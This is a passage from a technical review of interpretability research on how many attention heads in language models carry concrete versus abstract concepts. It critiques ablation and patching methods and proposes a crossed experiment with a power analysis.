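The researchers looked for the heads that make models behave in a similar way. For each problem, they wrote three variants with different content and the same right answer, and three with a different relation and a different right answer. They patched a head's output from each variant into the original problem and measured how far this lowered the right answer's logit relative to the wrong one's. The head's content score is the average drop for the variants with different content, and its abstraction score is the average drop for those with a different relation. The "content-sensitive" heads have the highest content score minus abstraction score, and the "abstraction-sensitive"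 heads have the lowest.

Content-sensitive heads tended to be in earlier layers than abstraction-sensitive ones. Studdiford and Lupyan chart the distributions but do not give layer numbers. They then removed up to half of a model's heads, in order of each ranking or at random, and measured the model's agreement with humans and its accuracy. Agreement is the correlation between the model's preference for the right answer and the share of people who got the problem right. Their accuracy measure is the model's average preference for the right answer, in logits.

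The table gives the differences that their regressions estimate. A negative number means that removing content-sensitive heads did more damage than the alternative.

| Measure | Models | Content-sensitive vs abstraction-sensitive heads removed | Content-sensitive vs random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with humans | Gemma-4-12B | −0.20 | −0.21 |
| Agreement with humans | 15 models | −0.14 | −0.12 |
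| Accuracy (logits) | Gemma-4-12B | −0.42 | +0.65 |
| Accuracy (logits) | 15 models | −0.27 | −0.26 |

The results for agreement with people are consistent. Removing content-sensitive heads made models resemble people less, while removing abstraction-sensitive heads had about the same effect as removing random ones. The results for accuracy are less clear. Across the 15 models, removing content-sensitive heads reduced accuracy the most, though the evidence is only moderately strong. In Gemma-4-12B, the model studied most closely, removing random heads reduced accuracy the most and removing abstraction-sensitive heads the least. The order was the same in a second set of problems that varied only the object.

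These results don't show that models can do without heads for abstract structure, because Gemma-4-12B solved only 61% of the problems, where guessing would give 50%. If it seldom applied the right rule, removing the heads that represent the rule would do little harm to its performance. Agreement with humans isn't a good measure of rule-following either, because the human participants were right only 71% of the time. A head that helped the model ignore the difference between coffee and stew would make it more accurate but its answers less like people's.

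The ranking could also put heads in the wrong group, because the scores are positive or negative depending on the direction of the effect. Suppose a head responds only to the relation and works against the right answer, so that patching it from a variant with a different relation raises the right answer's logit by 1. Its abstraction score is −1 and its content score is 0, so the content score minus the abstraction score is 0 − (−1) = 1. The head would rank as content-sensitive even though the content has no effect on it. Ranking heads by the absolute size of their effects would avoid this.

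To cover more models, Studdiford and Lupyan estimated the scores from what each head adds directly to the two answers' logits. This method misses heads that detect the relation early and pass it on to other heads. They found that, on these problems, the estimates agree well with the effects of removing single heads. That makes the omission less of a concern, but it doesn't show how well the method finds heads that work together.

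### How many heads a rule needs

Three of these studies give a count that one can compare with the size of the model.

| Study | Rule | Heads | Share of the model's heads | What the count refers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Grammar with deep nesting | About 12 of 432 | 2.8% | Heads that stand out when removed one at a time |
| Li and Webb | ABA and ABB | 3 of 144 | 2.1% | Heads that change the answer when patched one at a time |
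| Pinier and colleagues | Eight longer patterns | 125 of 5,120 | 2.4% | Heads whose joint removal brings accuracy below 25% |

The similar percentages are probably a coincidence, because the counts measure different things. Three heads in a small transformer infer the rule but don't apply it. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 125 heads together breaks the behaviour, but many of them may contribute little. The point at which accuracy drops below 25% is also approximate, because the researchers tested only certain numbers of heads, and the next lower number was 80.

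The evidence suggests that following an abstract rule can depend on a few percent of a model's heads, which may still be around a hundred in a model with thousands. Identifying the rule seems to involve more heads, or at least different ones, since the pattern remained readable after 130 heads closely associated with it were removed.

It is less certain that the heads in these counts are specific to rules. Pinier and colleagues don't report whether removing the 125 heads also harms tasks without a pattern, such as answering a factual question with four options. If it does, the heads may serve in-context learning or multiple choice in general. The experiments also don't test the form of an argument in the strict sense, because none compares "if P then Q; P; therefore Q" with an invalid form such as "if P then Q; Q; therefore P" while varying what P and Q stand for. How many heads logical validity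 involves is therefore still unknown.

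## The cases compared: whether abstractness predicts how widely a concept is spread

In the experiments so far, researchers altered between 0.1% and 4.7% of a model's heads, for concepts ranging from colours to grammar. The table lists the main cases, with concrete concepts first and rules last.

| Study and concept | Sense of "abstract" | Selection score | Intervention | Heads altered | Outcome |
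|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basile and colleagues: country names | Hardly abstract | Word-list score | Sign inversion | 0.8% (8 of 1,024) | Lower quiz score on country questions |
| Basile and colleagues: colours | Not abstract | Word-list score | Sign inversion | 0.8% (8 of 1,024) | 27% of colour words left in captions |
| Gandikota and colleagues: shapes | Concrete, but independent of language | Effect of patching queries | Patching outputs | 2.8% (32 of 1,152) | Only the shape changes in 82% of answers |
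| Su and colleagues: "French" | Low concreteness | Cosine with an autoencoder direction | Sign inversion | 2.4% (5 of 208) | French answers fall from 85% to 2% |
| Su and colleagues: "reasoning" | Low concreteness | Cosine with an average over maths prompts | Amplification | 0.5% (5 of 1,024) | 0.8 points more on maths problems |
| Basile and colleagues: sentiment words | Evaluative in name | Word-list score | Sign inversion | 0.8% (8 of 1,024) | 10% of sentiment words left in captions |
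| Basile and colleagues: toxicity | Evaluative | Word-list score, incomplete list | Sign inversion | 3.1% (32 of 1,024) | 49% to 66% of toxic responses left |
| Li and colleagues: truthfulness | Evaluative | Classifier accuracy | Adding a vector to each head's output | 4.7% (48 of 1,024) | Truthful and informative answers rise from 30.5% to 43.5% |
| Todd and colleagues: antonymy and five other tasks | Mostly relations | Average effect of patching | Adding the heads' summed output | 2.2% (10 of 448) | Accuracy rises from 5.5% to 57.5% |
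| Opiełka and colleagues: antonymy | Relation | Similarity across formats | Adding the heads' summed output | 0.1% (5 of 5,120) | "Sweet" gains 49 points as the answer to "salty" |
| An and colleagues: grammar | Rule | Rise in perplexity | Removal, one head at a time | 2.8% (12 of 432) | Worse predictions on nested sentences |
| Pinier and colleagues: patterns such as AAABAAA | Rule | Effect of patching | Setting outputs to zero | 2.4% (125 of 5,120) | Accuracy falls from 71.5% to below 25% |

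Country names and colours each involve 0.8% of attention heads, while most of the abstract concepts involve between 2% and 5%. This apparent trend depends on the figure chosen from each study. Basile and colleagues tried 8, 16 and 32 heads for both colours and toxicity. The table gives 8 for colours because 8 heads were enough to remove most of the colour words, and 32 for toxicity because smaller sets had less effect. Using 32 for colours and 8 for toxicity would swap the two percentages.

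The researchers also chose most of the other numbers. Su and colleagues fixed the number of heads at five, while Li and colleagues and Opiełka and colleagues used the number that worked best. The figures for grammar and patterns are closer to measurements, but the grammar figure is the number of heads that stand out individually, while the pattern figure is the number whose joint removal brings accuracy below a threshold.

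Expressing the counts as shares of each model's heads creates a further problem, because the models differ in size. "French" and the second antonymy experiment each involved five heads, but five heads are 2.4% of one model's total and 0.1% of the other's, so their shares differ by a factor of about 25.

The methods also vary with the concepts. A word-list score is useful only for a concept with its own vocabulary, so researchers used classifiers for truthfulness and worked examples for relations and rules. They mostly inverted heads for words and languages, added vectors for truthfulness and relations, and removed heads for rules. Adding a vector shows how few heads are enough to push the model towards an answer, while removing heads shows how many the model can lose before it fails. Ten heads could be enough to make GPT-J produce opposites even if it normally uses fifty.

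Colours and sentiment words are the only pair in the table tested with the same model, score, intervention and kind of outcome, and which of the two is more widely spread changes from model to model.

### Concreteness ratings and attention

Two studies grade how abstract each word or concept is and apply the same measure to all of them. The first, *Grounded Concreteness* (Roy, Wang and MacLellan, 2026), draws on an idea from psychology, that people rely more on context to understand abstract words than concrete ones. It tests for a similar effect in the attention patterns of four Llama models, two trained only on text and two that add image training to those same text models.

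They measured how widely each token spreads its attention by the entropy

H = −Σ a log a

where a is the share of attention that goes to each token. If a head attends to one token only, the entropy is 0. If it attends equally to eight tokens, the entropy is log 8, or about 2.1. Roy and colleagues averaged the entropy over all the heads in a layer and correlated it with human ratings of how concrete each word is. A negative correlation means that abstract words spread their attention more widely. The table gives the average correlation over all layers.

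| Pair of models | Text only | With image training |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller (8B and 11B) | −0.12 | −0.16 |
| Larger (70B and 90B) | −0.02 | −0.10 |

Roy and colleagues conclude that the effect is stronger in models trained on images. This holds within each pair but not across pairs, since the smaller text-only model (−0.12) shows a slightly stronger effect than the larger image-trained model (−0.10).

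All four correlations are weak, and the strongest accounts for less than 3% of the variation in entropy. In the 70B text-only model, the correlation is positive in 32 of the last 48 layers, so concrete words tended to have more widely spread attention in those layers.

Some of the effect may have little to do with meaning. Articles and prepositions without a human rating got a score of 0, and names without one got the maximum of 5, so the correlation partly reflects the difference between function words and names. Roy and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not control for how often each word occurs in the training data.

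More importantly, entropy measures how many tokens a head attends to, not how many heads a concept involves. A single head has high entropy if it attends to a hundred tokens, and a concept can be spread across fifty heads that all have zero entropy because each attends to only one token.

### Abstractness and the range of layers

The second study grades concepts instead of words, and measures spread over layers. In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry (2026) gave models 250 pairs of contrasting texts for each concept. At every layer, Henry measured the distance between the average activations of the two classes of text, divided by the variation within them. This separation usually peaks at one or more layers. A concept's "zone" is the stretch of layers around a peak, from one low point to the next. Henry predicted that more abstract concepts would have wider zones because a model would need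 more layers to build them.

Across six concepts and 22 models, the correlation between abstractness and width was 0.29. A later run with 17 concepts and 45 models gave 0.31. Henry calls the first result exploratory because it covered few concepts and counts the second as partial support.

Henry, an independent researcher, retracts some of the paper's claims in version 2. Version 1 reported that one of seven predictions held and another partly held, but version 2 confirms none. Most of the retractions concern other predictions, but there are several reasons to be careful with this one too.

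Henry personally ranked the concepts by abstractness, although the original plan was to use published concreteness ratings or a dictionary hierarchy. Henry made the ranking before looking at the widths, which reduces the risk of bias, but other people might rank the concepts differently. The first analysis also left out a seventh concept, credibility, because its widths varied so much.

The later run's p-value, about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, was calculated as if its 765 measurements were independent, but they cover only 17 concepts. With 17 independent concepts, a correlation has to exceed 0.48 to be significant at the 5% level. The correlation to compare with that threshold is the one between the concepts' average widths and their ranks, which could be higher than 0.31 because averaging over models removes noise. Henry acknowledges that the measurements are not independent and relies on the size of the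 correlation rather than the p-value.

The first test covered certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence, but no concepts like colours or country names. Henry treats negation as one of the more concrete concepts, but nobody can see or touch it. The test therefore compares evaluative and epistemic concepts with relational and grammatical ones, all of which are abstract in some sense.

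The width of a zone is also a questionable measure of how gradually a concept forms. The zones divide up the whole network, so a wide zone may mean only that the separation has few peaks. A concept with a single peak gets a zone that covers every layer, as causation does in GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers.

The width also doesn't measure how many heads are involved, because the residual stream contains the summed output of all heads and MLPs. Two heads, one in layer 5 and one in layer 15, could produce a zone ten layers wide, while thirty heads in layer 10 could produce a narrow one.

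### Counting characters with eleven heads

Even a concrete property of text, such as the length of a line, can be spread across several attention heads. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. To do this, the model has to count the characters since the last line break.

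When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each value of this count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a curve that twists through six dimensions. The model therefore doesn't seem to store the count along a single direction, although a linear probe on the residual stream predicts it with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect.

Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers do so with an R² of 0.97. Each first-layer head's output lies along an almost straight line, and the curve appears only when these outputs are added.

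This can be useful if, for example, each count corresponds to an angle on a circle. Suppose one head writes the cosine of the angle and another writes the sine in a perpendicular direction. The first head writes 0.5 for both 60° and 300°, so its output alone does not distinguish them. The second writes 0.87 for 60° and −0.87 for 300°. Together, the two outputs give every angle its own point on the circle.

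Claude 3.5 Haiku does something similar when it estimates how many characters still fit on the line. Three heads in the same layer contribute to this estimate. One of them writes nearly the same vector for 5 remaining characters as for 17, and the other two distinguish the two cases.

The model needs several heads here because it has to distinguish many values, and the same could be true of colours. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work in which colours, ordered by hue, lie on a similar curve. Inverting eight heads may be enough to remove most colour words from a caption, but telling neighbouring shades apart could involve more heads.

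Eleven heads is still few, about as many as Todd and colleagues used for antonymy. So the example shows that a concrete property can need more than one or two heads, but not that it can spread over hundreds.

### One head, several jobs

A count of heads also doesn't show how much of each head a concept uses. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) used a visualisation tool to examine heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku on ordinary text. One of the heads that measure line width turned out to have three unrelated functions: it connects each line break to the previous one, the two parts of a year such as 1776 (which the model splits into "1" and "776"), and the pieces of long words such as "interpretability". Inverting this head to study line width would therefore also affect how the model handles years and long words.

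Another head connects mostly place names. Luger and colleagues tested it on 185 sentences, each of which listed five cities as belonging to a country when one of them did not. In 98% of the sentences, the country name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own. Part of what the head does is therefore to pick out a place by a relation, that of not belonging to the country. A researcher who relied on a list of place names might have classified it as a head for a concrete concept. Luger and colleagues stress that they have explained only part of what it does with places.

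A task can also make a head look more specialised than it is. Earlier work identified a third head as one that selects the answer to multiple-choice questions, but on ordinary text it seems to pick out whatever the model has marked as relevant, for example in a dialogue between two speakers. Heads like this might account for some of the 125 heads in the pattern experiment, where every prompt had four answer options.

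Luger and colleagues also distinguish heads that share a task from a single function that can be seen only by looking at several heads together. They suspect that such functions exist but know of no confirmed example in a real language model. The line-breaking heads are not an example, because each can be understood on its own. If abstract concepts were functions of this kind, ranking heads one at a time could miss them.

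### Self-repair

Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one has a more general problem, which is that other parts of the model often make up for some of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair, and backup heads are one cause of it.

Layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream, can also reduce the measured effect of removing a head. Suppose heads A and B each add 3 in the direction of "red", and the rest of the stream has a length of 4 in a perpendicular direction. The stream's total length is √(6² + 4²) = 7.2, so after rescaling to length 1 the red part is 6/7.2 = 0.83. Without head A, the total length is √(3² + 4²) = 5 and the red part is 3/5 = 0.6. Head A supplied half of the red signal, but removing it lowers the rescaled signal by only 28%.

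Self-repair is most misleading when the model codes a concept redundantly. If any one of three heads is enough for the right answer, removing them one at a time never changes the answer, so each head has a measured effect of zero and the concept seems to be absent from the heads. A concept that depends on a single head involves fewer heads, yet it would show a full effect and look perfectly localised.

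Removing several heads at once would reveal the redundancy, but only if the researcher knew which ones to remove. A model with 1,024 heads has about 524,000 pairs and 178 million sets of three, so researchers need a ranking to choose which sets to test. The effects of single heads cannot provide that ranking if they are all zero. Denoising (patching from an intact run into a corrupted one) avoids this problem.

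Qwen3-VL-8B's Chinese answers are a similar case, since they switched to English only when Gandikota and colleagues zeroed two sets of heads together.

Henry reports a similar problem with concept directions. In Gemma-2 models, removing one direction had a mean effect of 0.37, compared with 0.50 at the peaks across all models. But patching restored the concept almost completely. Henry attributes this to a distributed code, in which removing one direction leaves much of the concept in place.

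It is unclear whether models encode abstract concepts more redundantly than concrete ones. If they do, removing one head at a time would make abstract concepts look absent or less widely spread than they are.

### The case for a real difference

The best reason to expect abstract concepts to involve more heads is that they may take more steps to compute. A model mentions a colour by raising the scores of a few words, and one late head can do this for all of them. Judging whether a statement is true requires the model to retrieve the relevant fact, compare it with the statement and take account of words such as "not", and each of these steps could need its own heads.

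Some of the evidence fits this account, such as the early-layer classifiers that ranked negated statements the wrong way round, and the smaller effect of sign inversion on toxicity than on colours. Henry's correlation also supports it, though weakly.

The strongest reply is that this account compares the whole computation for truth with only the last step for colours. Before a model can describe a jumper in a photograph as red, it has to find the jumper and recognise its colour. The word-list score leaves out heads that do this unless they also write in the directions of colour words. A comparison that includes the earlier heads for truthfulness should also include the earlier heads for colours.

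On this view, the number of heads depends on how many steps a concept takes and how many values the model must distinguish, rather than on abstractness itself. Counting characters is concrete but takes at least eleven heads, while Li and Webb found that a small transformer could tell the abstract patterns ABA and ABB apart with three. Abstract concepts might still need more steps on average, in which case abstractness would roughly predict how widely a concept is spread, but only because it tends to go with complexity.

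### The case against

There is also a reason to expect abstract concepts to involve fewer heads. "Opposite" applies to thousands of words, and a rule such as ABA applies to any words. A head that handles such a concept or rule would be useful in far more texts than a head for a particular fact, so training should be more likely to produce it. The answer-selection head seems to be general-purpose in this way, and Todd and colleagues found that many of the same heads matter for different relations.

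The existing results are at least compatible with this. A few heads were enough to make models produce opposites. Maiorca describes sentiment and quantity words in captions as behaving like colour words, although the exact numbers vary between models.

The strongest reply is that researchers have mostly studied abstract concepts that are easy to test. Most antonym questions have a one-word answer. Su and colleagues, for example, left out "bravery" and "humor". Concepts like these might be spread over many heads without any of the experiments detecting it.

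Shared heads are also weaker evidence of localisation than they seem, because a head that passes on whatever relation the examples show can help produce antonyms without containing anything specific to antonymy. The information that distinguishes opposites from synonyms might come from many other heads, or from MLPs.

The caption experiment compares the two kinds of concept most directly, but with so few sentiment words it couldn't have detected a moderate difference.

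## An experiment that would test abstractness apart from separability

A better test needs many more concepts, chosen so that abstractness and the lack of a word list don't always go together. The design below is this reference's own proposal, which combines published methods and has no results yet.

### Four kinds of concept

If colours depend on 4 heads and unfairness on 16, the difference could arise because unfairness is more abstract or because no word list covers it. Testing two more concepts would help separate these explanations. Words for virtues are abstract but easy to list, while a country that a text implies without naming is fairly concrete but hard to list. If virtues also depend on 16 heads and the implied country on 4, abstractness is the more likely explanation. If virtues depend on 4 heads and the implied country on 16, the lack of a word list is more likely.

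The experiment therefore crosses abstractness with separability. Each cell of the table gives one concept, a passage that contains it, and a matched passage that doesn't.

| | A word list captures it | No word list captures it |
|---|---|---|
| **Concrete** | Colours: "She wore a red scarf" / "She wore a new scarf" | Australia, implied: "A kangaroo crossed the road" / "A deer crossed the road" |
| **Abstract** | Virtues: "They praised his honesty" / "They praised his cooking" | Unfairness: "Both boys painted the fence, and their aunt paid just one of them" / "… paid each one of them" |

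Each concept needs about a hundred pairs, with the wording adjusted until both twins have the same number of tokens. Both twins are followed by the same yes-or-no question, such as "Does the passage mention a colour?" or "Does anyone act unfairly?" Because the question is the same, the word "unfairly" can't give the answer away. Measuring every intervention by the change in the logit difference between "yes" and "no" makes the effects comparable across concepts.

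"Abstract" here means low in concreteness, as rated by people who don't know the hypotheses. Virtues and unfairness are abstract but also involve a judgement, so about half of the abstract concepts should be neutral, such as units of time or a deadline that a story implies.

Separability also needs checking. A word list for Australia could include "kangaroo", so the passages should use many different clues. The researcher then builds the best possible list of 50 words from half of the passages and counts how many of the remaining passages it classifies correctly. The list should classify nearly all the colour passages correctly, but for the implied country it should do little better than guessing, which would get half right.

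### Separability, word frequency and difficulty

To measure separability, the researcher trains a linear probe on the residual stream at the last token of the passage. A probe at the end of the whole prompt could simply detect the coming "yes". The probes for all concepts use the same layers and the same number of training passages, and the test passages use clues that don't appear in the training passages.

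Accuracy may be close to 100% for most concepts, which would hide the differences between them. A better measure is the distance between the two groups' average probe scores, in standard deviations. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, a distance of 4 gives 97.7% accuracy and a distance of 6 gives 99.9%, so concepts with nearly equal accuracy can still differ clearly in distance.

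The analysis should be run both with and without separability as a covariate. If abstract concepts involve more heads only because they are harder to separate, abstractness will predict the number of heads without the covariate but not with it.

The second covariate is word frequency, measured on the words that differ between the twins. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had five Pythia models repeat sequences of tokens, and searched for the circuit separately for common and rare tokens. The circuits for rare tokens were systematically larger. Yet the connections specific to one frequency band also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model a core common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The larger circuits were therefore not reliable evidence of a different mechanism. If the abstract passages contain rarer words,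 they could appear to involve more heads for the same reason.

The third covariate is difficulty, which one can measure by the model's logit difference before any intervention. *Failure by Interference* (2025) lists how many heads it takes to recover most of a model's performance at matching brackets, counting a head separately at each position. Llama-2-7b needed 9 heads for one bracket, 24 for two and 50 for three. The number doesn't rise steadily in every model, as CodeLlama-7b needed 31, 23, 5 and 152 heads for one to four brackets. Still, if the questions about colours are easy and those about unfairness are hard, we could mistake an effect of difficulty for one of abstractness.

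### The same three scores for every concept

Every head gets three selection scores for each concept: the share of its output that SOMP can reconstruct from a word list, the similarity of its outputs across formats (measured by representational similarity analysis), and its patching effect. If no word list fully captures a concept, the experiment uses the best incomplete list available, as was done for toxicity.

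The choice of score strongly affects which heads rank highest. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B by how much they attend to the relevant part of an image. Two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads. When they changed only the tokens whose attention the score counts, a median of 49 of the top 100 heads stayed the same.

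For each score, the researcher copies the outputs of the top head from the passage with the concept into its twin, then does the same with the top 2, 4, 8 and so on up to all the heads. The researcher plots the effect as a curve against the number of heads, because a single count would depend on an arbitrary cut-off. For the same reason, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) defines circuit size only for a fixed search algorithm and a stated threshold.

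A poor ranking can make a concept look widely spread. Suppose an answer depends equally on four heads. If a score ranks them first to fourth, the top two heads are enough to reach half the full effect, but if it ranks them 10th, 20th, 30th and 40th, it takes the top twenty. The participation ratio provides a check because it is calculated from the effects of single heads and doesn't depend on any ranking.

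With a hundred pairs for each of 52 concepts and a model with 1,024 heads, patching each head separately takes about 5.3 million short runs per format. Researchers often use gradients to estimate the effects instead, but *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that such estimates were negatively correlated with the measured effects near the end of training. Anyone who uses gradients should check a sample of the estimates against effects measured by patching.

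The researcher should also mean-ablate the same heads in the passages that contain the concept, to see which ones the model needs. Self-repair can hide some of these heads, so the ablation curve may differ from the patching curve.

### Choosing heads on one format and testing them on another

The researcher chooses the heads with English yes-or-no questions, then tests them with French questions and with multiple-choice questions answered with a letter. These tests check whether the heads only handle the wording of one question.

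Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) gave an early warning about this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, where they trained two-layer transformers to match brackets. They simplified an attention head by keeping only a few dimensions of the vectors that determine what it attends to. With four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. A different simplification, which let the head attend to only one token, did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting. The claim that "these eight heads handle unfairness" is also a simplification, and it could lead us to underestimate or overestimate how well the full model does on a new format.

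Later work found similar failures in pretrained language models. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found two groups of sentence templates for subject–verb agreement whose circuits in GPT-2 small shared almost no connections. They doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, since people can phrase a task in countless ways.

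Heads chosen with one prompt format can still matter in a very different one. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) chose eight heads of Pythia-410M using prompts that contained only long runs of symbols and a yes-or-no cue. They then gave the model sixteen reports in ordinary English, such as "the item is not closed", and asked whether more of them supported one state than the other. Zeroing the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers.

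### Random heads and other concepts

The experiment needs to compare the selected heads with random heads from the same layers, and their effect on the concept with their effect on other concepts. Huang (2026) did both for GPT-2 small in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*. Huang chose five heads using half of a set of word-copying prompts and tested them on the other half. Zeroing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.05 for heads from the same layers, and none of 1,000 random draws lowered it as much.

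In the second comparison, the five heads affected copying more than arithmetic, but the difference was not clearly larger than for random heads (p = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker still in a rerun with more prompts (p = 0.274). The heads matter, but perhaps not for copying in particular. The same could be true of heads for unfairness, so the researcher should test each concept's heads on all the other concepts. This would also identify heads that merely turn any detected concept into a "yes".

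Huang also found an error in existing code for zeroing a head. The code did the zeroing after the layer had mixed the outputs of all its heads. The resulting effects had a correlation of only 0.06 with the correct ones, and none of the top five heads were the same. The same error may have affected the faithfulness scores of Choi and colleagues.

The comparison needs more than one random set. In another experiment, Kadir and Sonntag forced 100 heads to attend to a chosen part of an image and measured how far the answer followed, on a scale from −1 to 1. Random sets from the same layers scored anywhere from −0.34 to 0.84, so a researcher who drew only one could have concluded that the selected heads were special or that they were worse than chance. None of the selected sets clearly beat its random sets. When Kadir and Sonntag instead blocked the heads' access to the image, two of the selected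 sets had a larger effect than all 250 of their random sets. With 20 random sets, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so several hundred would be better.

A patch may also carry more than the concept. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied a head that Qwen2.5-7B needs for sums with clock times. Copying the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, but copying it from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34, so the first increase is not evidence that the patch transferred addition. For unfairness, the corresponding control is to copy from a different passage in which nobody acts unfairly, and to subtract that effect from the effect of copying from an unfair passage.

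Some of the selected heads may be unnecessary. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested whether six known circuits match the full model's performance, contain everything the task requires and have no unnecessary connections. The two circuits built by hand passed all three tests. Of the four found in trained models, one passed two tests, one passed a single test and two passed none. About half of the connections in one circuit, for comparing years, could be removed without making it less faithful to the model. In the proposed experiment, the researcher should therefore remove each head from a selected set in turn and check whether the effect changes.

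The measures need testing too. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) recommends trying a method on models whose mechanism is known, and repeating the analysis with randomised labels. Here, one could build small transformers in which a concept uses 1, 4 or 16 heads and check whether the curve and the participation ratio recover these numbers. Shuffling the labels "with" and "without" would show what participation ratio to expect from noise alone.

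### Judging what the model writes

A second task tests whether the concept still affects what the model writes, which a "yes" or "no" doesn't show. The model summarises each passage in one sentence while the researcher ablates the selected heads. The researcher counts the listed words in the summaries, and readers who don't know which heads were ablated answer the question about the concept from the summary alone.

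The two measures can disagree because a sentence can convey a concept without naming it. "She wore a scarf like a fire engine" conveys the colour, and "The aunt paid only one of the boys" conveys the unfairness. Readers should also answer a question about another detail, such as what the boys painted. If they can no longer answer it, the intervention has damaged the summary as a whole.

Trained edits would be a poor substitute for ablation because they can work even at random heads, as Wang and Veitch found for truthfulness. The type of outcome also matters, because the heads with accurate classifiers kept a slight advantage over random ones on multiple-choice questions.

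### How many concepts are needed

The hypotheses are about concepts, so the sample size is the number of concepts. Using more prompts makes each concept's measurement more precise, and testing more models shows whether a result is general, but neither increases the sample size. Red and blue would hardly count as two independent concepts, because they probably depend on many of the same heads.

Suppose the true correlation between abstractness and the number of heads is 0.4, which would account for 16% of the variation. Fisher's transformation turns a correlation r into

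z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

which is approximately normal with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n concepts. For r = 0.4, z is 0.424. To have an 80% chance of detecting this in a two-sided test at the 5% level, z must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. This gives

n = (2.80/0.424)² + 3 ≈ 47

Henry's 17 concepts would have had about a 35% chance of detecting such a correlation. A true correlation of 0.3 would take 85 concepts.

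The analysis of abstractness must also control for separability, word frequency, difficulty and whether a list captures the concept. Each of these four variables adds one to the required number of concepts, which brings it to 51. Rounding up to 52 gives four equal cells of 13.

Noisy measurements further raise the number of concepts needed. If only 60% of the variation in measured head counts reflects real differences between concepts, a correlation of 0.4 shrinks to 0.4 × √0.6 = 0.31, and detecting it takes about 80 concepts even without the other variables. The researcher can estimate this share in a pilot study by measuring each concept twice, with different passages.

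### What each hypothesis predicts

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't refute a hypothesis, because the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect. The researcher therefore has to set a threshold for refutation in advance. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* argues for such thresholds because they prevent a researcher from quietly replacing a failed claim with a weaker one.

In the table, "correlation" means the correlation with the number of heads needed for half the full effect, after accounting for the other variables. With 52 concepts and four other variables, an observed correlation of 0.13 has a 95% interval that reaches just under 0.4, so a correlation of 0.13 or lower is evidence against an effect of the size the experiment was designed to find. An observed correlation above 0.29 has an interval that excludes zero.

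| Hypothesis | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Abstractness spreads concepts over more heads | Virtues need more heads than colours, and unfairness needs more than an implied country | The correlation with abstractness is below 0.13 |
| The lack of a word list does | An implied country needs more heads than colours, and unfairness needs more than virtues | The correlation with the lack of a list is below 0.13 |
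| Poor separability does | Within each cell, the less separable concepts need more heads, and equally separable concepts need similar numbers in all cells | The correlation with poor separability is below 0.13 |
| The differences come from the selection score | Concepts of different kinds need similar numbers of heads under the same score, or their order changes with the score | The same property of the concepts has a correlation above 0.29 under all three scores |

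The first three hypotheses can all be true at once, in which case the analysis estimates how much each property contributes. For these three, the patching score should be the main measure, since the word-list score disadvantages concepts without a list. The participation ratio should lead to the same conclusion. If it doesn't, the shape of the curves may explain why. For example, abstract concepts might have one strong head and a long tail of weak ones.

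A correlation between 0.13 and 0.29 would leave a hypothesis undecided. That is a real possibility with 52 concepts, and the remedy is to add more by a rule fixed beforehand.

### What the design cannot settle

The experiment tests only one sense of "abstract". Relations such as antonymy and rules such as ABA don't suit a comparison between passages that contain a concept and passages that lack it, so they would need their own crossed design.

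A researcher also cannot assign abstractness to concepts at random. Abstract concepts may take more steps to compute or cover more varied cases, and the measure of difficulty only partly captures these differences. The probe also measures separability imperfectly, so if separability is what matters, some of its effect will remain after the adjustment and may look like an effect of abstractness.

*Position* (2026), a paper on the hidden assumptions behind causal claims in interpretability, points out that a patch can take effect through a pathway that is normally dormant. Heads that can make the model detect unfairness when patched may therefore not be the ones it ordinarily uses. Ablation helps check this, but it can also disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the concept.

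Finally, the experiment counts only attention heads. If MLPs do most of the computation for abstract concepts, those concepts could depend on few heads and still be spread widely across the rest of the model.
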